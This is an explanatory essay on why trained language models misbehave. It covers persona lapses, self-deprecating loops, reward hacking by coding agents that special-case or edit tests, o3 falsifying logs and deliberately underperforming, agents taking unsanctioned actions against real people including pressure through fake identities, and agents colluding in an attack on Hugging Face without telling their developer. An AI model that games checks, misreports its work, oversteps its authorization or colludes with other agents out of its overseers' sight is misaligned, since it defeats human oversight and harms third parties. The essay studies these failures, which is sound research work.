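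Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. Claudius's instructions misleadingly mentioned email when it was communicating over Slack, a workplace messaging service, and perhaps this encouraged it to doubt what people told it. The length of the experiment may also have mattered, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. It relied on notes instead, and a false statement in them could later look like an established fact.

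RL does little to explain the timing. The same trained network ran the shop before, during and after the episode, so whatever changed on March 31 was in the text the model was reading. RL might still have made Sonnet 3.7 more prone to such lapses, but Project Vend cannot show whether it did, because there was only one episode and no comparison with a less heavily trained model.

The persona explanation works better because it allows both context and training to affect which character the model simulates. The instructions described Claudius as a digital agent, but they also described it as the owner of a business and gave it a name, an email address and a home office. Nearly all the business owners in the pretraining text are human. Once the record contained a conversation with Sarah and a visit to sign a contract, a human owner became an even more likely author of the next message. Such a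 person might wear a blazer and tie to win back annoyed customers.

Some evidence from inside other models suggests that this kind of slide can happen. Anthropic cites Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to being the Assistant. Pushing a model's activity the opposite way seemed to make the model stop identifying as an AI, and certain conversations, especially emotional ones, shifted models the same way without any intervention. The direction was already present in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional humans. Sonnet 3.7's argument about Sarah was the sort of exchange that might cause such a shift, though nobody has shown that it did.

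The persona explanation is weaker on the details. It would fit a shopkeeper in overalls, or one who accepted correction at once, equally well. It predicts only that a model that loses track of being an AI will take on a recognizable human character. The Simpsons' address supports this prediction, because it is very familiar from American popular culture and could not have come from a real memory.

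### Is there anything left for prior erosion to explain?

Prior erosion would gain support if false claims became both more common and less human as RL increased. The o-series comparison is some evidence that they became more common. But o3's clipboard and Claudius's tie are thoroughly human details, which are false because a model claimed them rather than a person.

RL may instead have eroded the model's training as an Assistant. Neil Chowdhury, a Transluce researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, suggested that the kind of RL used for the o-series may amplify problems that standard post-training usually reduces but doesn't fully remove. A chatbot learns that it has no laptop mostly after pretraining. If outcome-based RL weakened that lesson, we would expect o3 to write more like the people in its pretraining text and make more human-sounding mistakes.

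Calibration is the best candidate for something models gain in pretraining and then really lose. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the statements it gives a 70 percent probability are true. Kalai and colleagues say that pretrained models do fairly well on related measures. Vempala argues in a talk that later training destroys calibration by treating "I don't know" as an error. After such training, a model that once gave September 10 a 1 in 365 chance of being someone's birthday might state that date with complete confidence.

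Even this loss depends on how answers are scored. A reward that deducted points for confident errors would push the model toward declining to answer, and could involve just as much RL. For instance, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-5's smaller reasoning model declined 52 percent of SimpleQA questions, compared with 1 percent for o4-mini, and its accuracy was only two percentage points lower. Returning to the base model's calibration isn't quite what a developer should want either, because a perfectly calibrated predictor asked for an unknown birthday would still name a date, and would be wrong 364 times out of 365.

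## Why did Gemini models insult themselves when they failed?

Google's Gemini models blamed themselves when they failed, sometimes at great length, whereas OpenAI's o3 tended to blame equipment it didn't have when users caught it in an error. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* places the Gemini reports between June and early August 2025. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) describes a June case in which Gemini called itself a fool who had made too many mistakes to be trusted, then deleted all the code files it had created.

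The best-documented case comes from a Reddit user who left Gemini to debug a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* recounts the log. Two attempts after expressing that optimism, Gemini called itself an absolute fool for missing an error. Four attempts later it announced the moment of truth, then immediately wrote "I am defeated". It made more than 20 further attempts, during which it called itself "a broken man" and predicted that it would have a stroke. Windows Central's *Google's Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding* quotes a passage in which it said it looked forward to being "free from this torment" once the test passed. In its final report, Gemini said the bug was in its own brain. It declared itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and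 a series of ever larger things, up to all possible and impossible universes, and then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

Google treated this as a software fault. On August 7, Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product lead, called it an "annoying infinite looping bug" and joked that Gemini was not having that bad a day. According to Windows Central, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic and that Google had already shipped updates to address it. Neither explained what caused the loop or what the updates changed.

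A loop explains the last 86 sentences well, but not the changing complaints during the long run of attempts before them, or why the repeated sentence was an insult. PC Gamer suggests that Gemini picked up this tone from the many programmers who write online about similar struggles. That would explain the mentions of a broken man and a disgraced family, since a language model is not a man and has no relatives. But other developers also train on programmers' posts, so the posts can't explain why the reports were about Gemini.

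### Pokémon and the AI Village

Gemini also responded dramatically to trouble in a video game. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a project in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue. When its Pokémon were low on health, its reasoning kept returning to the need to heal them or escape the dungeon. Google calls this simulated "panic" and reports that the model's reasoning got noticeably worse at the same time. The model stopped using its path-finding tool for whole stretches, and viewers of the live stream learned to recognize these episodes. The panic may not have caused the poor play, since a difficult dungeon could produce both.

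Like Claudius in Anthropic's shop, Gemini relied on its own notes, and a false statement in them could take a very long time to undo. Google calls this context poisoning. Gemini once spent many hours looking for tea to give a thirsty guard, which is the solution in later remakes of the game but not in the original. So an error can start with something the model learned in pretraining and persist because the model keeps rereading it in its notes.

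The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies pursue broad goals together for weeks. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, two regular viewers, describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as a martyred middle manager that looked down on the other agents but berated itself when its own work failed. It once led the group in a week of documenting 26 supposed software bugs. When the Village's director explained that the problems were mainly user error, it wrote in its memory that this had "fundamentally invalidated my entire operational framework". Gemini 3 Pro was more suspicious than self-critical. It suspected that it was in a test, and it described routine jobs such as managing its inbox as military campaigns.

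Pride and self-abuse often go together in people, so finding both in one model gives the persona explanation some support. That support is weak because Kozobarich and Horwitz call their account far from rigorous and suspect that a smaller model rewrites the reasoning viewers see. The agents also influenced one another, and Claude models came to treat the imaginary bugs as real too. AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro*, a profile on the Village's own website, is much more favorable. It features the line "The environment is stable. We are clumsy" and credits the model with maintaining much of the group's shared software.

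### Rejecting every answer

A controlled study gives much better evidence. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Gemini and Google's openly released Gemma. They gave the models tasks and rejected every answer. Some tasks were impossible number puzzles, such as reaching 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 along the way. Others were ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is. Conversations lasted three to eight turns, and the rejections ranged from neutral to sarcastic.

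The team collected 4,000 responses per model. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the most negative quotation in each response and scored it from 0 for no negative emotion to 10 for a complete breakdown. The scores measure only wording, and "distress" below means only that kind of wording. A second model rescored 260 responses and came within a point of the original score on 78 percent of them. Some scores are still odd. Claude Sonnet 4.5's worst puzzle response got a 6, though the most emotional thing in it seems to be the word "FORBIDDEN!" in capitals. Small differences between the calmer models therefore mean little.

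Such errors can't explain Gemma's large lead. More than 70 percent of the eight-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B reached a score of 5 or higher, compared with less than 1 percent for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemini 2.5 Flash also criticized itself, apologizing for its "persistent and frankly astounding inability" to solve a puzzle. Neither Gemini model collapsed into broken grammar and rows of crying emojis, as Gemma did. The team turned off the models' thinking where it could, so the behavior doesn't require a long chain of thought.

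Google's models may not be the only ones that do this. In an earlier, informal test, a small Microsoft model called Phi-4-multimodal scored 5 or higher in 20 percent of its responses by the fifth turn, compared with 34 percent for Gemma. Phi's distressed responses were much less coherent than Gemma's.

Soligo and colleagues then changed what Gemma saw during the impossible puzzles.

| What Gemma saw | Average score | Responses scoring 5 or higher |
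|---|---|---|
| Rejections and its own earlier replies | Rose from 1.5 to 5.5 over eight turns | 70–80% |
| "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejections | Stayed at about 1.7 | Almost none |
| Rejections, with its earlier replies hidden | Rose from 1.7 to 3.4 | About 14% by the fifth turn |
| The whole history pasted into one message | 5.7 by the eighth turn | 77% |

Gemma's distress scores stayed flat when nobody told it that it was wrong, so failing at a task was not enough to produce much distress. In the compiler case the user had left, but each failed test may have had the same effect as a rejection.

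Hiding Gemma's earlier replies greatly weakened the effect, so the model's own text amplifies the distress. The experiment removed the failed solutions along with the complaints, so it can't show which part of that text matters. This amplification also can't be the whole explanation, because the other models had their own failed attempts in context and didn't show the same distress.

### Did post-training create the trait?

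Base models are not trained to hold conversations, so Soligo and colleagues compared how different models continued the same unfinished responses. They took 20 distressed responses from Gemma, half to puzzles and half to other questions, and cut each off where the emotional language began. They also cut the puzzle responses off after 20 tokens to see whether a model would express distress after a neutral start. They had Claude reword the fragments to sound less like Gemma. The base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo each wrote 50 continuations of every fragment.

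The three base models behaved similarly. On puzzles, none averaged above 1.5. On the other questions, 14 percent of the Olmo base model's continuations scored 5 or higher, compared with 8 percent for Gemma and 5 percent for Qwen. Post-training then made Gemma more prone to distress and the other two less so. From a neutral start, 2 percent of continuations from Gemma's base model had high scores, compared with 6 percent from its post-trained version and zero from the post-trained Qwen and Olmo models.

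Post-training therefore amplified a tendency Gemma already had. Olmo's base model was the most prone to distress on ordinary questions, but its post-trained version was calmer. A model's pretraining therefore does not fully determine how its Assistant will respond to failure.

The size of the increase is less certain. The 2 and 6 percent figures are about 10 and 30 continuations out of 500, all from the same ten fragments. Claude also reworded only the last reply in each conversation. The earlier replies were still in Gemma's own words, which may have made the post-trained Gemma more likely to continue in the same tone.

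Soligo and colleagues had no access to versions of Gemma from the middle of post-training, so they could not tell whether SFT, preference training or outcome-based RL was responsible. Graders may have rewarded apologies, which taught the model to apologize excessively. Many of the worst Gemini and Gemma responses do begin by telling the user they are absolutely right. But Qwen and GPT-5.2 sometimes begin that way too, without going on to insult themselves, so a habit of agreeing with the user does not fully explain the insults.

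### A repair with 280 examples

To get calmer responses from Gemma, the team told it that it was naturally calm and added encouragement to each rejection. This lowered Gemma's average score from 4.3 to 2, though 10.5 percent of responses still scored 5 or higher. The team kept only conversations in which every response scored 0 or 1, and removed the encouragement from the prompts. It then paired 280 of the calm responses with frustrated responses to the same puzzles.

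Like Olmo 3's developers, the team trained directly on the pairs, using direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, DPO increases the quantity

β × [log(π(calm) / a(calm)) − log(π(frustrated) / a(frustrated))]

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, a is the probability that the original model assigned to it, and β was 0.1. The quantity grows when the calm response becomes more likely or the frustrated one less likely.

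One pass through the 280 pairs reduced the share of responses scoring 5 or higher from 35 percent to 0.3 percent. The improvement extended to ordinary questions, although all the training examples were puzzles. Gemma's scores on tests of math, science and emotional understanding did not fall. The calm examples weren't perfectly calm, and one that scored 0 includes the words "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase".

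SFT on 650 calm responses, mixed with ordinary training data, did not work. A version with responses in the style of an enthusiastic teacher made Gemma slightly worse. Soligo and colleagues found that SFT made Gemma's answers much longer, which may have left more room for complaints. SFT also lacks the second term in the DPO formula, so it never directly makes a frustrated response less likely.

The repair seems to have done more than suppress particular words. Training only the last 20 layers of the network had little effect, while training a few layers near the middle worked almost as well as training them all. The repair made Gemma much less likely to start a severe outburst, but when the team started the repaired model partway through one, 38 percent of its continuations still scored 5 or higher, about the same as for the base model. One would expect this if the distressed character learned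 in pretraining was still available.

### The Assistant axis

Gemini's self-insults might be a lapse from its usual character, as Claudius's blazer seemed to be, or part of that character. The direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to being the Assistant could help distinguish the two. To find this direction in versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally as it processes each token.

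They asked each model to play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 responses. The team averaged the activations over the responses in which the model really took on the role, and did the same for responses in which it acted as itself. The Assistant axis is the difference:

v = average activation as the Assistant − average activation across the roles

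This closely matches the main way the roles differ, with consultants and reviewers near one end and ghosts and bards near the other. Projecting an activation onto v gives a number that measures how much the model resembles its usual Assistant at that moment.

Moving a model's activations along the axis also changes its behavior. When Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen's activations away from the Assistant end and told the model to act as a debugger, it said its name was Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. They also pushed the activations of base models toward the Assistant end. These models then completed "My job is to" more often with helping professions such as therapy and less often with religious callings, and Gemma's base model described itself less often as anxious or impatient. Post-training therefore seems to have built the Assistant largely from helpful human characters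 that the model had already learned.

The team then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it when a user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response.

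With this measure, we can define persona consistency as how reliably a model stays within its normal Assistant range over a given set of conversations. It has weakened if a newer version leaves that range more often, or moves further outside it, in the same conversations. Weaker consistency differs from a change in the Assistant itself, because an Assistant that always insults itself could be perfectly consistent. It also differs from erosion of the pretraining prior, because a model that acts like a despairing programmer is still drawing on human text.

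It is not yet clear whether Gemini's outbursts are lapses in consistency. The models hardly drifted in the coding conversations that Lu and colleagues simulated, but the users were asking for help rather than rejecting every answer. None of the three models was run as a reasoning model. "Calm" was among the traits closest to Gemma 2's default Assistant, which suggests distress would be a departure from it, but Gemma 3 may have a different default.

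Lu and colleagues also developed a method that could settle the question for Gemma. Activation capping prevents a model from moving too far from the Assistant by changing an activation h to

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, τ is the lowest position allowed and v has length 1. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula moves it up to 5. A position of 7 stays the same. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful responses to prompts that assign the model a harmful character by nearly 60 percent, without harming its general abilities. If capping Gemma during repeated rejections stopped the self-abuse, weak persona consistency would be the likely cause. If Gemma stayed near the Assistant end and still insulted itself, the trait would belong to its Assistant.

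### A character, a loop or a side effect?

The evidence suggests that most of the language came from a human character. In Gemma's most frustrated responses, words such as "struggling", "myself" and "breath" were unusually common, while Gemini tended to use "unacceptable" and "inexcusable". Claude used little that was stronger than "ugh" and "argh". These all resemble human reactions to failure, but each model sounds like a different person. The character explanation is weakest for Gemma's worst responses, such as "I AM FORGET NEVER", because hardly anyone would write that even in a panic.

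Feedback from the model's own text better explains how a conversation reached that point. This also fits Google's description of a looping bug, though that description leaves out the rejections and the differences between model families. Those differences are the best evidence that the self-insults are a side effect of post-training, since the base models had similar tendencies before it.

The Gemma results are also evidence against a simple version of prior erosion, because post-training made a human-sounding behavior more common. They are much weaker evidence about reasoning training in particular, because Gemma's distress appeared without a separate chain of thought and nobody outside Google can tell from these experiments whether RL contributed to it.

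## Why do coding agents do more than they were asked, or fake success?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software mostly on its own, reading files, editing them and running tests, sometimes for hours. When Gemini models got stuck, they sometimes insulted themselves. Some other agents made unfinished work look finished, and users complained that agents changed things they hadn't been asked to change.

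People often use "overeagerness" for three different behaviors. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a website's login page. If the agent fixes the bug and also redesigns the page, it has done unrequested extra work. If it can't reach the server, finds a colleague's password and logs in with it, it has gone beyond its authorization, even if the fix required access to the server. If it leaves the bug in place but gets the test for it to pass, it is reward hacking. Strictly, that term applies to training, where passing the test earns a reward, but researchers also use it for the same behavior in a finished model.

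Outcome-based RL does little to discourage extra work. A test suite gives the same score to a two-line fix and a two-hundred-line rewrite that works equally well. Extra work can even raise the score, because some tests check cases that weren't in the request. A human reviewer would soon object to the rewrite, so an agent can score well in training and still annoy its users.

Unauthorized actions can start in a similar way. Developers want agents to persist because hard bugs are often fixed only on the fifth or sixth approach, but that approach may be one the user would have forbidden. In its technical report on an incident from the summer of 2026, OpenAI warns that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. Any harm from an unauthorized action usually falls on somebody outside the task, and the score doesn't include it unless the developer has built a check for it.

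### How a test can reward a fake solution

Suppose a developer gives an agent ten tests and asks it to write a function that counts the days between two dates. The agent's function ignores leap years, so it passes nine tests but fails one, returning 1 instead of 2 for the number of days from February 28 to March 1, 2024. The agent could correct the function or tell the developer that leap years don't work. It could also add a line that returns 2 for exactly those two dates, which programmers call special-casing. All ten tests would then pass, but the function would still be wrong for 2028.

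Now suppose the developer trains the agent with DeepSeek's method, giving a reward of 1 if all ten tests pass and 0 otherwise. Out of 16 attempts, none solves the problem properly, two admit that leap years don't work, and two special-case the dates.

| Attempt | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits the faulty function without comment | 12 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Reports the fault honestly | 2 | 0 | −0.38 |
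| Special-cases the two dates | 2 | 1 | +2.65 |

Training makes special-casing more likely, and it makes honest reports of failure and silent failures less likely by the same amount. If one of the attempts had been a proper solution, it would have received the same reward as the special-cased ones.

A developer can change these incentives. Suppose an honest report of failure earns 0.2, and special-casing earns 1 if it goes unnoticed and −1 if a reviewer catches it, which happens with probability d. The expected score for special-casing is then 1 − 2d, which falls below 0.2 once the reviewer catches more than 40 percent of the fakes. The drawback is that an agent with less than a 20 percent chance of solving a problem now does better to give up at once.

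A model trained on human code will probably special-case tests sometimes even before any RL, since people also hard-code answers and disable tests that get in their way. The model could learn the trick in pretraining, and the trick could then become common because RL rewards it.

### Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3

Anthropic traced one such habit in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to the model's training. The system card reports that the model occasionally special-cased tests, usually by returning the expected values directly and sometimes by altering the tests to match its own output. It typically tried several general solutions first, debugging when they failed the tests, and resorted to special-casing after repeated failures, particularly when the tests conflicted with one another.

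Anthropic states without qualification that this behavior emerged from reward hacking during RL. The company could read the training transcripts, so its claim is stronger evidence than an outsider's inference, though it gives no rates and doesn't identify the tasks responsible. Automated classifiers found the habit in those transcripts after user testing had missed it, and Anthropic partly fixed it before release. Anthropic also searched the model's reasoning on 9,833 varied prompts and found no reward hacking, so the habit seems to have depended on the situation.

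Sonnet 3.7 often commented in the code that a line was a special case for a particular test. Someone trying to deceive the developer would be unlikely to point this out. The comments therefore suggest a habit of getting tests to pass by any available means more than a dishonest character, although the model may have been following the custom of commenting unusual code.

METR's 2025 tests of o3 show how much the situation affects how often it cheats. METR found cheating in about 30 percent of o3's runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that includes making programs run faster, but in under 1 percent of its runs on HCAST, a larger and more varied collection of software tasks. RE-Bench let o3 see the program that scored its work, which probably explains much of the difference. When someone outside METR repeated one of the RE-Bench tasks, a language model used as a judge classified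 all ten of o3's runs as cheating. Clarifying the instructions made no difference, but an instruction that described the situation more fully reduced the number to three.

Researchers who built a broader set of such tests found that reasoning training with RL substantially increased the rate of exploitation, while a larger reasoning budget had a weak effect. Developers also use large numbers of tests as rewards during this training, so the result does not show whether exploitation rose because the training eroded the pretrained prior or because of how the model was rewarded.

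### Tasks with no honest solution

Someone usually has to read an agent's code to tell whether it cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this by using tasks that no honest agent could pass. The researchers took programming problems from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In a simple example, the instructions ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, but a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions rather than the tests, so any pass counted as cheating.

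They made two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes the expected answer in a single test, while the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so no ordinary function could pass both. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. Some of the tasks came from SWE-bench, which uses real bugs in open-source software. For these, the team threw out any changed task that still passed with the original human fix or with no fix at all. This removed 8.8 percent of the one-off tasks and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones.

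GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. It cheated on only 2.9 percent of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short, self-contained problems. The agents also had more tools on SWE-bench, so the difference may not come from the problems.

These rates count only successful cheating. An agent that tries to fake a pass and fails scores zero, just as an honest one does. This may partly explain why Zhong and colleagues generally found more cheating by more capable models. It also means that GPT-4.1, the one OpenAI model in the study without reasoning training, may have had a low rate because it was less inclined to cheat or because it was worse at it.

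The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often agents cheated on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. With the loosest prompt, which told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85 percent of the time. "Cheating" is a harsh word here because the prompt's two requirements were incompatible, but both rates stayed above 85 percent after the researchers removed the requirement to pass the tests. When the prompt told the agents to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 percent and o3's to 33 percent. On SWE-bench, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

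Giving the agents an acceptable way to fail worked better there. In the main experiment, an agent had to keep working for a fixed number of turns. It could submit up to ten times and got a report of the failed tests after each submission. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the task by asking for human help.

| Model | Cheating on conflicting SWE-bench tasks | With the option to ask for help |
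|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | 12% |

Much of the cheating by these two models therefore depended on having no other way to finish. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Repeated attempts also increased cheating, as they had with Sonnet 3.7. Across the eight models tested, allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33 to 38 percent and the average pass rate on the normal SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent.

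The experiment counts against a malicious character more than against a human-like one. A model set on deceiving would have little reason to ask for help when it could fake the result. A policy of continuing until the tests pass, or until some other permitted ending appears, predicts the drop more directly. But an ordinary employee under pressure might also fake a result when the boss refuses to hear that the job is impossible, and admit the problem when the boss is willing to listen.

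The models also cheated in different ways. When Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they edited the tests more than 79 percent of the time, although the instructions forbade it. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including special-casing and functions that returned a different answer on the second call. These differences are easier to explain by each developer's own training tasks and rewards than by all heavily trained models converging on one alien way of working, which should make their cheating look more alike. However, Zhong and colleagues did not have access to those tasks and rewards.

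### Does learning to cheat change the character?

If the persona selection model is right, rewarding fake work should make the Assistant more dishonest in general, much as training on insecure code made it hostile in the emergent misalignment experiments. But in those experiments, researchers trained the model to imitate examples they had chosen. Cheating that a model discovers through RL might not have the same effect.

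Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Its researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then ran RL on real training tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave where there were no tests to pass. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developer's values. As a coding agent, it tried to sabotage software, including the study's own code.

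The best evidence that character was involved is that when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehavior. The rewards and the cheating were similar, so the difference must have come from what the cheating implied about the programmer's character. A fake solution is evidence of a dishonest programmer when the instructions forbid it, but if they permit it, honest programmers may be just as likely to write one. Reinforcing permitted fakes therefore does not favor a dishonest character.

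The study shows that cheating can spread in this way, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks where it would work. Sonnet 3.7 also learned to special-case tests through RL, yet Anthropic's search of its reasoning found signs of planning harmful actions in only 0.04 percent of the 9,833 conversations. Perhaps Sonnet 3.7 cheated too rarely in training to change its character, or its other training kept the Assistant honest elsewhere.

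### Misaligned actions without a misaligned persona

OpenAI and Apollo Research looked for a similar change in o3, using the saved checkpoints in which what words like "watchers" referred to had changed. OpenAI reports that none of the reasoning the team examined showed a misaligned persona, such as the "bad boy persona" that other researchers had found in emergently misaligned models. The team also gave o3 some of the questions from Anthropic's study, including ones about its goals, and again found no misaligned answers or reasoning.

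o3 nevertheless took misaligned actions often. In the test where it had to record readings above a permitted limit, it falsified the log in 95.2 percent of samples late in capabilities RL. That prompt gave o3 a goal and pushed it hard to pursue it, so the figure says little about what o3 would have done unprompted. Another test had no such push. o3 first answered a survey privately and then had to give a copy to a safety board, which would deny it upgrades if the answers showed too much interest in power. The rate of misaligned actions in this test was high throughout the period and ended close to where it began, so this portion of RL did not create the behavior.

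RL did change how much o3 reasoned about what someone might reward or check. It increasingly searched its surroundings for a grader that it assumed existed. In another test, o3 learned that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its release, and it reasoned about being evaluated more often as RL went on. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score would prevent its release, there was no such increase. A general tendency to talk about tests would have grown in both versions, so it seems more likely that o3 learned to work out what a situation rewards when it has something to gain.

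These findings don't contradict Anthropic's. The model in Anthropic's study cheated successfully and often, so training repeatedly reinforced behavior that suggests a dishonest character. In the stretch of o3's training that OpenAI examined, successful reward hacking remained very rare across all the training tasks. RL therefore reinforced mostly real solutions, which honest programmers also write, so the persona selection model gives no reason to expect such a character in o3.

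Successful hacking was rare in the portion of o3's training that OpenAI studied, which is harder to reconcile with how often o3 cheated on RE-Bench. o3 may have learned to cheat in another part of its training. Or it may have learned to look for whatever determines the score, and then found a scoring program it could exploit on RE-Bench. The published chains of thought don't settle the matter, since OpenAI says that one cannot read o3's reason for a misaligned action directly from them.

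A policy of earning scores can also be humanlike. The pretraining text includes many students who ask whether something will be on the exam because they want a good score. A trait and a policy differ in how far the behavior extends. A dishonest character should appear in unrelated conversations, as it did in Anthropic's model, while a policy of earning scores should appear mainly where the model has some sign of being scored. By that measure, o3's behavior during capabilities RL looks like a policy.

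After the later stages of training, the released o3 falsified the log in only 0.7 percent of samples, but the rate at which it deliberately answered questions badly had risen over those stages from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. OpenAI does not know whether falsification fell because o3 came to act well for good reasons or because it learned to keep its reasoning about graders out of the chain of thought.

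### Mythos 5 and a stranger's software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several AI agents. *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* (Constellation Research) reports that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The models were in configurations that are not commercially available.

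Mythos 5 may have acted this way because it thought none of this was real. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for four other incidents in 2026, in which an outside partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access but had connected it to the internet by mistake. That explanation does not cover the UK test, so we cannot tell from it whether Mythos 5 misunderstood its situation in the same way.

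Another possibility is that a model can learn to give good answers about conduct in one setting without learning to act on them in another. This apparently happened in Anthropic's study of cheating, where a model that had learned to cheat was given ordinary safety training based on chats. It then behaved well in chats but continued to misbehave when working as an agent. Nobody outside Anthropic has compared Mythos 5's safety training with its training on long tasks, so it is unknown whether the same thing happened to that model.

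### Self-sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident

In another case, agents gave up their own chance of success to help other agents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents separately on an extremely difficult cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 eventually took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened.

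The attack resembles the cheating on coding tests. The agents were trying to get answers to a test they could not pass honestly, and they often recognized that attacking a real company was outside their assignment. But some also volunteered for risky experiments that could ruin their own results and might help the other agents. This baffled observers, because RL is supposed to favor behavior that earns more reward, and an agent that sacrifices its result earns less.

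Part of the explanation is that some of the volunteers had little to lose. Axios reports that they included agents whose results no longer seemed likely to count, because they had already seen forbidden answers, and others close to the end of their runs. One reasoned that its own utility was perhaps already near zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." This cannot be the full explanation, though, because some agents that had solved the task legitimately also stayed to help.

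Noam Brown, who researches multi-agent systems at OpenAI, offered an explanation in a September interview published as *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026). *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！* (许), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that Brown suspects the agents learned to cooperate in training, where they met other agents only in highly cooperative settings, and carried the habit into a test where each was supposed to work alone.

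A shared reward can produce such a habit. Suppose five agents each have a 10 percent chance of solving a problem, and one of them can run an experiment instead of attempting the problem, which raises the chances of the other four to 20 percent each. If each agent receives only its own reward, the agent that runs the experiment sees its expected reward fall from 0.1 to zero. If every agent receives the team's total, its expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so training favors running the experiment. OpenAI has confirmed that it trains agents to work together, but it has not said how it divides the reward among them.

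*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that standard RL among several agents made language models opportunistic, even though they had started with a cooperative tendency. The researchers had to change the training method to get cooperation. This supports Brown's explanation, because it suggests that the Hugging Face agents' loyalty depended on particular training rather than on RL in general.

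Brown's explanation is still a suspicion, since OpenAI has published no experiment that repeats the test with agents trained differently. The agents may also have been following orders. If training had taught them to do work that other agents assigned, an agent could accept a ruinous task without weighing the benefit to the group. The record contains examples that fit each account. Some agents volunteered for explicitly altruistic reasons, and others acted after recruiters approached them.

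Brown defended training agents to cooperate, arguing that the alternative is to train them to compete with and deceive one another. If agents cooperate closely, a developer has to align one group instead of a thousand separate agents. Brown acknowledged that people at OpenAI disagree about this, and blamed the incident on the model's values rather than on the use of many agents.

The agents gave familiar excuses for what they did. One noted that the attack was outside its assignment and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Gizmodo compares this to people swept up in a mob. Another agent wondered whether to report some exposed credentials and decided, "That's not my task." The grammar is as clipped as o3's, but both excuses are common in human text, so the agents would not have had to learn them from a reward for cooperation. Only a handful of the 1,200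 agents considered telling OpenAI what was going on, and none did.

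## Are repetition loops and overlong reasoning a return of the original text predictor?

Reasoning models sometimes repeat a passage until they reach their output limit, without giving an answer. They also keep checking answers that they got right thousands of words earlier. The loops resemble the repetitive text of early language models. One possible explanation is that RL has undone the training that followed pretraining, so the model behaves like the original text predictor again. If so, base models should get stuck in the same ways as reasoning models, and looping should become more common as RL continues.

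### Repetition in GPT-2

A language model only assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, so a separate rule picks one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely one. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested several rules on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 base model. They gave it the openings of web pages, had it write up to 200 tokens, and counted a text as stuck if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. With greedy decoding, 73.66 percent of texts were stuck, compared with 0.28 percent of texts written by people.

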